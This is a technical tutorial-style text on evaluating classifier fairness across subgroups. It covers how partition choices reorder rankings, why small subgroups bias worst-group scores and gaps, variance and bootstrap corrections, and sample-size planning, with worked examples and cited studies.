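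Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, used this category in an early test of how finely to divide people. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods on Californian census data, treating the category as one group, two groups or more than ten. They always measured the largest difference in true-positive rates across the finest groups. Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest difference. On a task about commuting times, the method of Kearns and colleagues achieved the smallest difference, 0.03, when it treated the category as two groups. Small groups may have led the models to overfit, or learn accidents of the training data. That would justify merging groups in training but not in evaluation, for which Wang and colleagues recommend using the finest level possible, with error bars, and suggest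 adding results for the larger groups.

The category "other" needs separate thought because its meaning varies between datasets. In the 2000 American census, 97% of people who chose "other" as their race also chose "Hispanic" as their origin, so the label described a fairly definite group. Elsewhere it may cover people who have little in common. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of handling it in training: keeping it as a group, moving each member to the racial group of the most similar person, and leaving its members out. Keeping it often gave the best accuracy for those people in predicting employment, but moving them worked better for two of the training methods in predicting income. In an evaluation, moving people may also contradict how they describe themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of a non-binary person whom an algorithm assigns to a gender they do not identify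 with. It is better to keep "other" as a group and state who is in it.

Rules for excluding small groups vary. New York's rules let auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. In a test set of 500 people, that means groups of fewer than 10, which are too small to say much about, but in a test set of 100,000 it could mean a group of 1,999, which is plenty. A minimum count screens out groups that are too small more directly. Tomar required at least 25 people per group in the test set, though that is still few for estimating accuracy.

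Age has no natural categories, so someone has to choose the cut points. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, used seven models to predict law students' grades and measured each model's mean squared error in subgroups defined by sex and age. When they cut age at the quartiles instead of the median, the error in the worst group (the one with the largest error) rose for all seven models, by between 0.047 and 0.055. For the best model, it rose from 0.764 to 0.813. The increases were so similar that only one pair of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking.

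Age quartiles give groups of similar size, but they depend on who is in the dataset, so two evaluators may get different age groups. Cut points from a law or an official classification avoid this. For example, American employment law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination.

Labels may also be missing. When Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods, the audit recommended a different method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with a new seed and every label present changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, though those reruns also drew different records, which raises that figure. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used complete labels for scoring, so the experiment doesn't measure how much missing labels distort the subgroup scores.

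Some evaluators fill the gaps by inferring labels, for instance by guessing age from a photograph. Suppose that two groups are the same size, that a fraction e of each ends up in the other, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with whether the classifier is right. Then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If 10% of people are put in the wrong age group, C's measured age gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.048. Such errors can also change the frontier. Suppose the evaluator knows everyone's sex but infers their age, and misplaces a fraction e of people. In the crossed cells, C's measured worst-group accuracy is then 0.82 + 0.06e, while B's stays at 0.83 because B is equally accurate for everyone. Once one person in six is misplaced, C matches B's worst-group accuracy and still beats it overall, so B drops off the frontier. If the grouping mistakes are related to the classifier's errors, the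 measured gap can move in either direction. An evaluator who would rather not guess can make "unknown" its own subgroup, since computing its accuracy requires only the predictions and the true labels.

### How far rankings move in practice

To compare two rankings of the same N classifiers, evaluators often use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. (The formula is approximate when there are ties.)

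Liu and colleagues varied the partition while keeping the models fixed, which makes their work a fairly direct test. Their own method, ROME, looks for hidden groups in the data and trains a model to do well on the worst of them. One version, ROME-MoE-S, finds the groups from sensitive attributes alone, and the other, ROME-MoE-AS, uses all the recorded facts. On one dataset, the task was to predict violent crime rates in American communities. The researchers divided communities at the median by their share of Black residents, Hispanic residents or young people, and crossed two of these attributes at a time. The last three columns give the worst-group error under each partition:

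| Model | Overall error | Hispanic and young | Black and young | Black and Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME-MoE-AS | 0.0204 | 0.0271 | 0.0319 | 0.0369 |
| Ordinary network | 0.0205 | 0.0285 | 0.0332 | 0.0402 |
| Ordinary mixture model | 0.0207 | 0.0286 | 0.0339 | 0.0404 |
| ROME-MoE-S | 0.0207 | 0.0287 | 0.0339 | 0.0407 |
| Fair regression | 0.0223 | 0.0298 | 0.0360 | 0.0379 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.0225 | 0.0300 | 0.0362 | 0.0381 |
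| Network without sensitive attributes | 0.0235 | 0.0326 | 0.0385 | 0.0418 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their main findings do not depend on one choice of partition, which is true of the winner but not of the order below it. ROME-MoE-AS has the lowest error in every column and is alone on the measured frontier under each partition, though its overall lead over the ordinary network is within the noise. ROME-MoE-S does better than fair regression under two partitions and worse under the third. The correlation between worst-group rankings is 0.99 for the first and second partitions but only 0.46 for the first and third. Fair regression limits the error in groups that the developer names, here the Hispanic and young groups, yet it did better relative to the other models on a partition it had not been trained for.

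The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to test items that mention only one, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". The rest of the item and the correct answer stayed the same. They ranked ten models on the original items and on the altered ones, in tasks such as recognising a stereotype or continuing a text. They report that rankings often became unstable, and that in several settings adding more attributes further reduced the agreement between the original and altered rankings.

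The rankings changed modestly for gender and race. The scores Zhang and colleagues publish for those pairs give rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.99. The lowest correlation comes from a task on which nine of the ten models scored above 0.9, so tiny differences decided their order.

A model's score can change a lot while its rank hardly moves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are right, of 0.471 at recognising stereotypes in items about gender. The score fell to 0.353 when the items also said "White" and rose to 0.641 when they said "Black". With "Black" added, the model got wrong about a third of the items it had previously got right and corrected 44% of its earlier mistakes, but it only moved from tenth place to ninth. These tests change the wording of the items, not how an evaluator groups people, so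 they show that rankings can depend on which identities a test includes, but not how often a frontier would change.

### A procedure for checking the ranking

An evaluator can test how much a result depends on the partition in four steps:

1. Choose a primary partition before looking at any scores, as with the unfairness measure, and write down the reason for it, such as a legal requirement or a known harm.
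2. List the other partitions that a reasonable critic might propose. These could include each attribute alone, the crossed cells, different age cuts and a version in which "other" is split up.
3. Score every classifier on the same test set under each partition, and recompute the frontier each time.
4. Report the frontier under the primary partition, the rank correlation between its worst-group ranking and each of the others, and the share of partitions under which each classifier is on the frontier.

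In the running example, suppose the crossed cells are the primary partition. By worst-group accuracy, the classifiers rank B, C, A under the crossed cells. They rank C, A, B when split by sex and A, B, C when split by age. The sex and age rankings each have a correlation of −0.5 with the primary ranking. With only three classifiers, the correlation has four possible values, so the frontier counts are more useful. C is on the frontier under all three partitions, and A and B are each on it under one.

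C's overall accuracy alone always keeps it on the frontier, so its place there is little evidence that it is fair. The useful finding is that A and B trade places on the frontier depending on their results for older women and younger men. Anyone who wants an alternative to C has to decide whether those subgroups matter for the intended use, which is why the reason in the first step is important.

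The correlation and the frontier counts can disagree, so an evaluator should report both. If the top two of ten classifiers swap places and the rest keep theirs, the correlation is still 0.99, although there is a new winner. In the crime data, the correlation fell to 0.46 but the frontier did not change. The counts also depend on the list. Adding the parallel format to the running example would put A on the frontier in two cases out of four instead of one out of three, without adding any new information. Evaluators should therefore keep near-duplicates off the list and not treat the counts as probabilities.

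### Does a finer partition always find something?

A critic may object that anyone who keeps dividing people into smaller groups will eventually find one on which a classifier performs badly. The refinement proof supports this, since splitting groups further can never raise worst-group accuracy. If each person is a subgroup, every classifier that makes at least one mistake has a worst-group accuracy of 0, so all such classifiers tie.

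There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting users into smaller groups. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that recommend films, jobs and music. Measured unfairness between groups grew as more attributes were crossed, and it was greatest between individual users. Crossing attributes also made the groups very small. In the jobs data, crossing degree, experience and field of study divided 523 users into 36 groups with a median size of 7. Comparing individuals instead does not solve the problem, because no individual measure reliably ranked the systems in the same order as the group measures did.

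The objection is correct that a lower worst-group score is not evidence against a classifier when the evaluator has only made the partition finer. But a comparison uses the same partition for all the classifiers, and the proof does not show that their order must change. If a classifier is equally accurate on both parts of a newly split group, its true score stays the same, as B's does under every partition. A fall in the true score therefore always reflects a real difference in performance, and the dispute is about which differences matter. Older women are a group that people can name in advance and that laws on sex and age discrimination already concern. "Everyone whom A gets wrong" is a group only because of A's errors, and every imperfect classifier has such a group.

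Groups that an algorithm finds fall between these cases. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups using general image features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray.

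To avoid chance findings, the researchers formed the groups on the validation set, scored them on a separate test set of 22,281 images, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. Some groups also had a recognisable meaning. One of the worst contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but the gain is uncertain because that test had only 200 annotated images.

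Using the model's predictions to form the groups creates a different problem. The algorithm filled the lowest-accuracy group mostly with images that the model had classified as positive, which almost guarantees a high true-positive rate (0.98 here) and a low true-negative rate (0.02). The group's accuracy of 0.61 is more informative, because it means that many of those positive predictions were wrong.

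Bissoto and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses in one model, and their method is reasonable for that. It would not rank several models fairly, because each would be scored on different groups, shaped by its own predictions. An evaluator who wants to use discovered groups in a ranking should form them once, from the images alone or with a model outside the comparison, and then score every candidate on those groups.

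## How small subgroups distort the measured gap and worst-group score

On a finite test set, each subgroup's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance. These errors average out over many test sets for any one subgroup, but not for the worst-group score or the gap. The lowest score tends to come from a subgroup whose accuracy was underestimated, and the highest from one whose accuracy was overestimated. Measured worst-group accuracy is therefore too low on average and the measured gap too large, and both biases grow as the subgroups get smaller.

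### Why the lowest measured score is too low

B's true accuracy is 0.83 in all four cells, so its true worst-group accuracy is also 0.83. In any one test, each cell is about as likely to score above 0.83 as below it. The lowest of the four scores is above 0.83 only if all four are, which happens in roughly one test in 16.

The bias occurs even when the subgroups are not equal. The lowest measured score cannot exceed the measured score of the truly worst subgroup, which on average equals that subgroup's true score. The lowest measured score is therefore, on average, at or below the true minimum. By the same argument, the highest measured score is, on average, at or above the true maximum.

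If K subgroups have the same true score μ and the same standard error σ, and their measured scores are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, then

E[lowest score] ≈ μ − m_K σ and E[gap] ≈ 2 m_K σ,

where m_K is how far the lowest of K standard normal draws falls below zero on average:

m_K = K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. There is no need to work out the integral, because quality engineers use the range of small samples to monitor production and have long tabulated the average range. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives the expected range as a constant, d2, times the standard deviation. The normal curve is symmetric, so m_K is half of d2. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists d2 as 2.059, 3.078 and 4.322 for 4, 10 and 40 draws, so m_K is about 1.03, 1.54 and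 2.16.

Suppose an evaluator has 4,000 test examples and a classifier that is right 83% of the time in every subgroup, however people are grouped:

| Equal subgroups | People in each | Average measured worst-group accuracy | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.801 | 0.058 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.749 | 0.162 |

The true gap is zero in every row. Going from 4 subgroups to 40 doubles m_K, but σ has a larger effect because it more than triples when each subgroup has a tenth as many people.

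When subgroups differ in size, the smallest one tends to have either the lowest or the highest score. If one of B's cells has 25 test examples and the other three have 325 each, the small cell has the lowest score in about 40% of tests and either the lowest or the highest in about 80%. An evaluator could easily mistake this effect of sample size for evidence that the classifier performs differently on that cell.

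### How a small test reverses B and C

With the crossed cells, B's true worst-group accuracy is 0.83 and C's is 0.82, so B is fairer. Suppose an evaluator tests them on 100 people per cell. B's standard error in each cell is √(0.83 × 0.17/100) = 0.0376, so its measured worst-group accuracy averages

0.83 − 1.03 × 0.0376 = 0.791.

The calculation for C differs slightly because its cells are not equal. The lowest score usually comes from one of its two older cells, both at 0.82, and m_K for two draws is 0.564. Their standard error is 0.0384, so the lower of the two averages 0.82 − 0.564 × 0.0384 = 0.798. Sometimes one of the younger cells scores even lower, which brings the average worst-group score down to 0.797. C therefore looks better than B on average, although B is truly better.

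| People per cell | Worst group, B | Worst group, C | Gap, B | Gap, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.077 | 0.103 |
| 2,500 | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| True scores | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.060 |

These figures use the normal approximation. For 100 people per cell, an exact calculation using the binomial distribution of the number of correct answers gives the same worst-group averages of 0.791 and 0.797.

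B's worst-group score drops more than C's because any of B's four cells can have the lowest measured score, while usually only two of C's can. The bias is largest for a classifier that performs equally well on every subgroup, which is the kind a fairness comparison is meant to identify.

With n people per cell, the two averages are roughly

B: 0.83 − 0.387/√n and C: 0.82 − 0.217/√n.

Models B and C have equal average worst-group scores when 0.170/√n = 0.01, which is at just under 290 people per cell. The average score ranks them correctly only with more people than that. The average gap ranks them correctly at both test sizes, with B's smaller than C's, but the true difference of 0.060 between their gaps shrinks to about 0.026 with 100 people per cell.

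The reversal also changes the frontier. C has higher overall accuracy than B, so it dominates B if its worst-group accuracy is also higher. A's average worst-group accuracy is about 0.736 with 100 people per cell, so A ranks last on that measure whether B or C ranks first. A frontier drawn from the average scores in the small test would contain only C, while the population frontier contains both B and C.

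If B and C make their mistakes independently, then in tests with 100 people per cell, C has the higher measured worst-group accuracy about 51% of the time, B has it about 39% of the time, and they tie in the rest. Averaging the results of many tests of this size would not help, because the average is biased.

### How biased the usual measures are

Other measures also overstate differences between groups, as the gap does. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this bias in five measures that researchers and fairness toolkits use: the gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, the largest deviation from the average, the mean absolute deviation, and the generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics. They found it too in the variance, which they added because its bias has an exact formula.

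Chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the mean absolute deviation, because it ignores the sign of each deviation. Suppose a subgroup's true score equals the average of all the subgroups, but it scores 0.04 above the average in one test and 0.04 below it in the next. The two deviations average zero, but their absolute values average 0.04.

For the variance, let σ_k be the standard error of the score in subgroup k. Then

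E[observed variance] = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k².

The second term is the mean sampling variance. It appears because each measured score is the true score plus an independent error, and the spread of the errors adds to the spread of the true scores. (Lum and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 when they compute a variance. Dividing by K, as many evaluators do, makes the formula slightly different.)

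In the running example with 100 people per cell, B's true variance is zero, but its observed variance averages 0.0014, all of it from sampling. That is higher than C's true variance of 0.0012, so B's cells appear to differ more, on average, than C's really do. C's observed variance averages about 0.0025, roughly twice its true value.

Lum and colleagues estimated the bias in all six measures by simulating 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, tried several lower limits, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure came out too high on average, even when all the groups had a true accuracy of 0.9. The bias grew with the number of groups, because more groups meant fewer people in each.

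This makes it risky to compare partitions. Lum and colleagues imagine a spam filter whose developers check its accuracy across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the true accuracy varies equally across both, the measured variation will tend to be larger for language, so the developers may spend their effort on the wrong problem. They may also give up accuracy to remove a difference that does not exist.

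### Correcting the variance, and why the bootstrap needs a second correction

The variance formula suggests its own remedy, which is to estimate the mean sampling variance and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k,

where Y_k is the measured score in subgroup k and n_k is the number of people behind it. Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for another purpose, and it later became popular for measuring how much results vary between studies. The answer is sometimes negative, in which case Lum and colleagues report zero. Replacing negative answers with zero brings back a small upward bias when the true differences are tiny.

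An evaluator also needs an interval around the estimate, and many would use a bootstrap to get one. They would draw a new sample of the same size from each subgroup, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recompute the measure. They would repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

That procedure works well for one subgroup's accuracy but badly for the variance between subgroups. Suppose B's true accuracy for older women is 0.83 and the test happens to measure 0.79. The resampled scores scatter around 0.79, so each one contains the original error and a new error of about the same size. Lum and colleagues show that if the true score is μ, a resampled score Y* has variance

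Var(Y*) = 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

which is almost twice the sampling variance of the original score. The ordinary correction removes only one of the two errors. Their double correction removes both, by subtracting the average over subgroups of

2Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)/n_k − Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)/n_k²

from the variance in each resample.

They tested the intervals on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged from 10 to 90. Their true accuracy was either 0.8 everywhere or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A good 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of tests. Over 1,000 tests of each kind, the actual percentages were:

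| True accuracy | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When all groups were equally accurate, neither the uncorrected interval nor the one with a single correction ever contained the true value of zero. The interval with a double correction did much better in every case. It contained the true value slightly more often than the intended 95% of the time when the groups were equal, and slightly less often when both accuracy and group size varied. Lum and colleagues used the simplest form of bootstrap and suggest trying others.

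They then applied the method to Adult, a widely used dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. They trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was 87.3% accurate on a test set of 30% of the data. American Indian and Eskimo people made up only 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people, and those over 85 made up only 0.1%, or about 15. Each group's true-positive rate is calculated from even fewer people, because it counts only the high earners.

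The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which seemed to show that true-positive rates varied by race and by age. With the double correction, both intervals included zero. The uncorrected result was weak evidence because a variance is never negative and is zero only when every group has exactly the same score. An uncorrected interval will therefore almost always exclude zero, whether or not the true rates differ. The corrected result means that equal rates are consistent with the data from this test set, not that the rates are equal.

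### What happens as groups multiply

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) examined how the number of groups affects image classifiers. They took photographs of birds, plants, textures and other subjects and redrew each in several visual styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. A group is one subject in one style, so 2 subjects and 2 styles give 4 groups, and 12 of each give 144. Style stands in for a demographic attribute, so the researchers can create as many groups as they like.

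As the groups multiplied, worst-group accuracy on two of the harder datasets fell to almost zero for most training methods, while accuracy over all the groups stayed relatively high. With every method near zero, the measure could hardly tell them apart. Mussard and colleagues explain the fall by treating group accuracies as random draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and give the expected minimum of G groups as

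μ − σ √(2 ln G).

This is an approximation for large numbers of groups. For four groups, it puts the minimum 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, but the correct figure is 1.03.

Noise is only part of the explanation. In this formula, σ includes real differences between groups as well as sampling error, and Mussard and colleagues note that a larger set of groups is more likely to contain one that is truly hard. In their experiments, the number of subjects rose along with the number of styles, so the classifiers also had more labels to choose from. A low score in the worst of 144 groups could therefore reflect sampling error, a truly hard group, or the larger number of labels.

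They propose a steadier alternative, top-3 worst-group accuracy, the average accuracy of the three lowest-scoring groups. They use it on the validation set to choose training settings such as the learning rate, but still judge the final model by its single worst group on the test set. They tested this on six datasets with one training method, which discards examples until all groups are the same size. With 64 groups, choosing settings by the top-3 average instead of the worst group gave higher final worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets. The gain was large for birds (94.2% against 84.2%) and plants (66.9% against 59.5%), but within the margin of error for aircraft. With 16 groups, the top-3 average did better on only three of the six.

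Top-3 accuracy is less suitable as the fairness score because it doesn't measure the worst group alone. In the running example, B's true top-3 accuracy is 0.83, while C's is (0.82 + 0.82 + 0.88)/3 = 0.84. C would rank above B even with unlimited test data, because one of its better-served cells counts towards the average. With only four groups, averaging three of them gives a score close to ordinary accuracy.

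### How rarely one group stays worst

The identity of the worst group can be as unreliable as its score. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, because its method is designed to make all the groups equal. The classifiers return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of cases in which that set contains the true label, and the target is 90%. The researchers use a separate sample of labelled images, the calibration set, to choose the threshold that decides which labels to include.

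One study used two image datasets, one of birds on land or water and one of celebrities with or without blond hair, each divided into four groups. With a single threshold, some groups had much lower coverage than others. For an ordinary model, the same group was worst in 85% to 100% of evaluations, depending on the dataset and the type of network. When each group had its own threshold, the most frequent worst group came last in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were equally likely to be worst.

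Worst-group coverage still seemed to miss the target, at between 85.6% and 88.4%, even though coverage averaged 90.2% across the groups. Octadion and colleagues therefore simulated a procedure that meets the target exactly, with the same numbers of images per group. Its worst-group coverage averaged 87.0% on the bird images and 88.5% on the celebrity images, compared with 86.6% and 88.0% in the real experiments, so almost all of the shortfall would be expected even from a valid method.

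Part of that shortfall is real in any single run, because each threshold depends on a limited number of calibration images, sometimes as few as 66. A group with an unlucky threshold gets lower coverage until someone recalibrates the model. But the affected group changes from run to run, so the result gives no reason to think that the method disadvantages any particular group.

This instability can occur even without small groups. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested toxic-comment detection with equally large groups. The observed worst group stayed worst in fewer than half of bootstrap resamples, compared with about nine in ten on two other benchmarks. Before trying to fix a model for its worst group, an evaluator should check how often that group comes last across resamples of the test set.

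### What correction cannot do

The correction for variance works because the bias in the variance depends only on the sampling variances, which the evaluator can estimate. The bias of the minimum also depends on how close together the true scores are, which the evaluator does not know. With 100 people per cell, the bias of the minimum is 0.039 for B and 0.023 for C. It would be close to zero for a classifier with one cell far below the others.

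Adding m_K σ back to every classifier's score does not correct the ranking. It would raise B's average from 0.791 to its true value of 0.830, but it would raise C's from 0.797 to about 0.834, when its true value is 0.820, so C would still rank above B.

Even a perfect correction fixes only the average error. With 100 people per cell, the corrected variances of B and C average the right values, 0 and 0.0012 (before negative estimates are set to zero). But the estimate from a single test has a standard deviation of about 0.001 for B and 0.002 for C. These are about as large as the difference between the classifiers, so many tests will still put them in the wrong order.

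*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a comparison as reaching its resolution limit when the statistical uncertainty is larger than the disparity. The paper proposes a score called significant excess, which counts only the part of a disparity that sampling noise cannot explain. The evaluator computes a confidence interval for the difference between a subgroup and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval.

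Suppose a bank approves 90% of qualified applicants overall but only 7 of 10 in a small subgroup. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the subgroup's rate extends 0.28 either side of 0.70. It includes 0.90, so the significant excess is zero. If the bank had approved 700 of 1,000, the observed disparity would still be 0.20, but the interval would extend only 0.03 either side and the significant excess would be about 0.17.

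Significant excess protects against false alarms, but it tends to miss real gaps, especially in small subgroups. A classifier can score zero because it treats people equally or because the test set included too few of them to detect a gap, so the score is better as an addition to the subgroup scores and their intervals than as a replacement.

Leaving small groups out also makes the measured gap smaller and steadier, but it is worse than reporting an uncertain estimate. Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how the model performs for them. New York's 2% rule for hiring audits would let an auditor omit the American Indian and Eskimo group in the Adult test set. That group's true-positive rate may be too uncertain to rank two classifiers, but if the table leaves it blank, readers can't tell that the test set included the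 group.

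## Deciding how many test examples each subgroup needs, and what to do when there are too few

Before collecting test data, an evaluator should decide how small a difference the test must detect. A test detects a difference when the measured difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, which happens only about one time in 20 when two subgroups are equally accurate. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size detects with a stated probability, called the test's power and usually set at 80%.

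### The planning formulas

To be significant at the 5% level, a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Squaring this total gives about 7.85, the constant in the formulas below.

Suppose an evaluator compares one classifier's accuracy in two subgroups, where its true accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the difference between them is δ. The number of people needed in each subgroup is

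n ≈ 7.85 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

C's accuracy is 0.88 for younger people and 0.82 for older people, so finding that gap takes about 550 people of each age.

Real subgroups are rarely the same size, and *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) covers this case. If older people are scarce, testing more younger people helps only a little, because the older group's own sampling error remains. With 2,000 younger people, the evaluator still needs about 360 older ones, and even with an unlimited number of younger people, about 320.

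Two classifiers can be compared on the same people. For each person, the difference between them is 1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of people for whom exactly one is right, this difference has a variance of d − δ², so the number of people needed is

n ≈ 7.85 (d − δ²) / δ².

For older women, B's accuracy is 0.83 and C's is 0.82. If exactly one of them is right for 10% of older women (d = 0.10), an evaluator who tests both classifiers on the same women needs about 7,800 of them to detect the 0.01 difference. Testing each classifier on different women would take about 22,700 for each. Using the same women reduces the number needed only if the classifiers make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, d would be about 0.29 and the evaluator would need about 22,700 women even when testing both classifiers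 on the same ones. An evaluator can estimate d from the validation set.

Ranking B and C reliably therefore takes far more than the roughly 290 people per cell at which their average worst-group scores are equal. Older women are a quarter of the population, so a random test set would need more than 31,000 people to include 7,800 of them.

The same formulas can be turned round to give the minimum detectable difference for a test set that already exists. This table assumes accuracies of about 0.85 and, for the last column, d = 0.10:

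| People in each subgroup | Between two subgroups | Between two classifiers on one subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.085 |
| 250 | 0.089 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| 2,500 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

For true-positive rates, n counts only people with a positive label, so the evaluator has to divide n by the share of the subgroup with that label to get the total number of people to test. Telling a true-positive rate of 0.90 from one of 0.80 takes about 196 people with the disease in each subgroup. If 1% of younger people and 3% of older people have the disease, the evaluator needs to test about 19,600 younger people and 6,500 older ones.

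### What existing test sets can detect

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on simulated patients so that they could control the disparities. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and grouped them by 15 attributes, such as race and insurance type, and by three pairs of attributes. This produced 78 cells. The median cell had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. They estimated that detecting an equalized odds difference of 0.05 takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, more than any cell had.

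Their power calculations give a power of 0.73 at 8,000 patients and 0.88 at 12,000, which suggests that even 8,000 is slightly too low and that 80% power takes about 9,500. They also list 0.016 as the minimum detectable difference at 8,000. This seems to contradict the power figure, because a test that usually detects a difference of 0.016 would almost never miss one of 0.05.

The paper does not explain the mismatch, but the two sets of figures appear to be based on different groups of patients. The power figures are consistent with counting only about one patient in seven, probably because only patients with the disease enter the true-positive rate. The figure of 0.016 is consistent with counting everyone. If this explanation is right, the minimum detectable difference in true-positive rates with 8,000 patients per group is about 0.054.

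Roy and colleagues also calculated a minimum detectable difference for each attribute, this time from the number of positives in its smallest cell. For age it was 0.33. The measured age gap was 0.113 and was not significant for any disease, but they warn that this does not show the model treats age groups equally. For income crossed with race, the smallest cell had less than one positive on average, and the minimum detectable difference was 2.98. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so no gap involving that cell could have been detected.

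These calculations explain why some large gaps were significant less often than smaller ones. The race gap of 0.274 was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while the food-security gap of 0.185 was significant for all 16. The smallest racial cell had about nine positives, and the smaller food-security cell had 123. Across the 15 single attributes, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of diseases with a significant gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable difference.

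A measured gap can be significant even when it is smaller than the minimum detectable difference, because it needs to reach only 1.96 standard errors, which is 70% of that minimum. The formula Roy and colleagues used also overstates the minimum, because it treats both groups as being as small as the smallest cell. Several gaps below their stated minimum were significant for every disease.

A study of real heart scans shows how little a handful of patients can reveal. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, examined a model that detects aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The dataset had 599 labelled scans, 505 of them from white patients. It came with three test sets of about 120 scans each, and each test set had only three to eight scans from each of the other racial or ethnic groups. These are the model's average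 balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Group | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73.6 | 62.7 to 83.8 |
| Black | 62.7 | 0 to 100 |
| Asian | 59.7 | 33.3 to 100 |
| Latino | 88.7 | 33.3 to 100 |

The interval for Black patients covers every possible score, and the intervals for the other two non-white groups are 67 points wide. Even the comparison by sex reversed between test sets. The model scored 89.4 for women and 60.1 for men in the first, but 71.3 for women and 75.6 for men in the second. Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to say whether the model is suitable for these subgroups.

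### When no result could be significant

In a very small subgroup, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small a subgroup must be for this to happen. Its test compares the share of favourable predictions in a subgroup with the share among everyone else. It uses the normal approximation if all four counts (favourable and unfavourable predictions, inside and outside the subgroup) are at least 30.

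If any count is lower, the test switches to a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a prior, the distribution assumed for the rates before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts. The default prior is flat, so all combinations of rates start out equally likely. The test then draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and calculates the difference for each pair. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the disparity is significant.

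According to Ferrara and colleagues, if a bank rejects 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can find that the bank disadvantages it. With the flat prior, the probability that the subgroup's true approval rate is above 10% after n rejections and no approvals is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This first falls below 2.5%, the cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when n is 35. If the bank rejects half of all applicants, a subgroup of 10 needs at least nine rejections for the same finding.

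The prior strongly affects the result in the smallest groups. If the bank approves 90% of applicants and rejects the only member of a subgroup, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.1² = 0.01 that the subgroup's approval rate is above 90%. This would count as significant, even though any single applicant has a 10% chance of rejection at the bank's overall rate. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that even a flat prior is a modelling choice. An evaluator should also set a minimum group size and check whether another reasonable prior changes the result.

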